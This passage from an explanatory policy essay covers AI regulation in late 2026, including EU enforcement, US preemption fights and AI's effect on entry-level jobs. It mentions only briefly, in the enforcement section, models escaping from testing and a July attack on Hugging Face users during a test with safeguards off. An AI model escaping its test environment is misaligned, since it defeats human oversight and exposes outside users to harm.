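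Competition still discourages caution. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. In September, the lawmakers who wrote the state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to negotiate a common pace and let outsiders verify it (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). The pact is still a proposal, and it might need the government's approval because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law.

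### Small experiments before wide release

Joshua Gans, whose model of learning by doing appears earlier, argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* sets out this proposal, which is another way to change what companies learn and when.

Such experiments are good at finding common harms that appear quickly. Suppose a company gives a new chatbot to 100,000 randomly chosen people and withholds it from another 100,000. If 5 in 1,000 people have a mental health crisis each year anyway, each group will have about 500 cases, and the groups could easily differ by 50 by chance. A chatbot that causes one extra crisis per 1,000 users would add 100 cases, which would stand out. If it caused one extra crisis per 10,000 users, it would add only 10 cases, and the experiment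 would probably miss the effect, even though the same rate among 800 million users would mean 80,000 extra cases.

Experiments on individuals also miss harms that depend on how many other people use a product. A company could look for these harms by releasing a product in some cities or colleges first, as Facebook did, though not as an experiment. But no general rule requires this, and a company that waits for the results may lose customers to one that doesn't.

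### Which authorities can act

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, authority is divided among states and agencies.

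| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Information requests, evaluations, restrictions, and fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Unclear reach over models still in testing |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety plans and incident reports | High threshold and small fines |
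| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Untested |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Safety audits by outside firms | More than a year away |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Promises of internal controls by six companies | Voluntary |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Under way | Possible action against unfair or deceptive practices | No power to approve models before release |

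The commission has used its powers cautiously. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the commission's first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. The commission has since sent further questions about the escapes from testing, but by mid-October it had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx.

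It may also lack jurisdiction over them. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think the exemption covers the July attack. A commission official told reporters that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market. That reading is sensible because Hugging Face's users were exposed whether or not the model was for sale, but a court may have to decide.

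Authority over sexualized images like those Grok made is clearer. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's new ban. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they kept "nudification" apps off their services. Legislators could write a narrow rule because this harm was easy to see and few people defended it.

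An official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies, but no federal agency has clear general authority to take a dangerous model off the market. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress to create that authority, along with mandatory incident reporting and liability rules, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

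### The attempt to override state laws

The federal government has spent much of the past year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the FTC has no power to override state law. But Colorado had already replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

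Officials can stop a bill through political pressure, even without the legal power to block it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

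Congress has also considered overriding state laws. A draft in June would have blocked them for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill that followed in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter rules than the federal ones. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month, so her version has a better chance when the new Congress meets in January.

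The technology industry reasonably complains about conflicting rules. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association pointed to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His group also claims that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A single national law would resolve the conflicts, but overriding state laws without imposing national duties would create a mandate gap, much as the 1965 cigarette labeling law did for warnings in advertisements.

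### A slow harm: fewer jobs for young workers

Most of these measures concern incidents, meaning events with a date and a victim. But AI may also be reducing the number of jobs for young people, and that loss would consist of thousands of vacancies that employers never advertise.

The best-known evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, who use payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In their August 2026 update, they found no widespread loss of jobs to AI, but they also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations, such as software development, was 19% below that of their peers. The gap compares groups of workers and may come from employers hiring fewer beginners, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs.

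Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, and many can be done from home. Beginners learn partly by watching colleagues and asking quick questions, so an employer whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. AI and remote work would then reduce hiring in many of the same occupations and at the same ages. The Stanford team reported in its first paper, in 2025, that the pattern also appeared in occupations less suited to remote work. This is evidence against remote work being the whole explanation, though it could still account for part of the gap.

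Another researcher, Wu, found no spike in unemployment among graduates. This weakens the most alarming accounts, but it is compatible with the Stanford result. Suppose 250,000 of a million young graduates would normally work in exposed occupations, and that number falls by 19%, or 47,500. If four-fifths of those 47,500 find other work or go back to studying, 9,500 are left unemployed, which raises the unemployment rate by about one percentage point. The other 38,000 may be earning or learning less than they would have in the jobs they wanted.

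### Who could confirm it, pay for it or act on it

Confirming the cause would require connecting employers' records of which tasks they have given to AI, AI companies' records of how customers use their models, and payroll companies' records of who gets hired. Researchers could then compare similar employers that adopted AI at different times, and separate out those whose staff work from home. For now, researchers depend on whatever data the companies choose to share. The government's monthly household survey is independent, but it covers only about 60,000 households, so it includes few people under 26 in any one exposed occupation. New York asks employers whether automation contributed to mass layoffs, but this misses employers that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

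It is also unclear who would pay to correct these harms. A company that trains beginners pays for the training, but a rival can hire them once they are useful. If many companies stop training beginners, the shortage of experienced workers may not become obvious until the 2030s. The employers and AI companies that save money have no legal duty to compensate a graduate who was never hired, and the graduate could hardly prove in court which product was responsible. Taxpayers would therefore have to pay, unless a legislature decided otherwise.

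No public body has a clear mandate to address the loss of beginners' work to AI. California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people (Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026)). It does not stop them from giving a beginner's work to AI. The AI Act's rules on hiring software mainly concern fair treatment of applicants and barely address the number of jobs. The US Labor Department can fund training but can't limit automation, and SB 53's incident reports will not cover the loss of beginners' work.

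Slower adoption would help here fairly directly. A student who chose a computer science degree in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, would typically have graduated in 2026 into a changed job market. If the change had taken fifteen years, later students could have chosen differently, and employers could have redesigned entry-level jobs as older staff retired. But slower adoption helps only if students can tell what is changing, so it too depends on good measurement.

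### The case against acting early

An authority that acts before the cause is clear may fix the wrong problem. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that don't work, while delay leaves people exposed to serious risks. In the jobs case, if remote work is the main cause of the gap, a tax on AI would slow a useful technology and leave young people just as short of work.

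The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. When Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he feared that rules aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. The newsletter AI Central argues in *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* that the laws proposed after the Hugging Face attack did not address its immediate cause, which was poor isolation during a test with the safeguards switched off. It adds that audits and compliance staff cost large companies proportionally less than small ones, so the leading developers may gain from the rules they now support.

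These are good reasons to choose remedies carefully, but weaker ones for leaving authorities without powers. Some remedies work even while the cause is disputed. A subsidy for employers who train beginners would help young workers whether AI or remote work is to blame. Similarly, the American rule requiring unleaded fuel for new cars worked without anyone having to settle what lead did to children.

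A legislature can set conditions for other remedies in advance. For example, it could allow a levy on automation only if official figures showed a gap of more than 10% for two years and the gap also appeared in jobs that people do in person. The levy would end after three years unless legislators renewed it. SB 53 already contains a condition of this kind. California may accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, but it must withdraw that permission if they weaken.

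Expiry dates have drawbacks too. Companies can wait for a rule to lapse, and public attention may have moved on by then. A temporary rule can also still do harm. Fiefia objected to the proposed three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a badly designed levy could do a lot of damage in that time. Legislators also need reliable figures to decide whether to renew a rule. Britain's Parliament had weekly counts of road deaths when it introduced the 30 mph limit as an experiment. A legislature that wanted to judge an AI employment rule in 2030 would need to start collecting comparable figures before the rule took effect.
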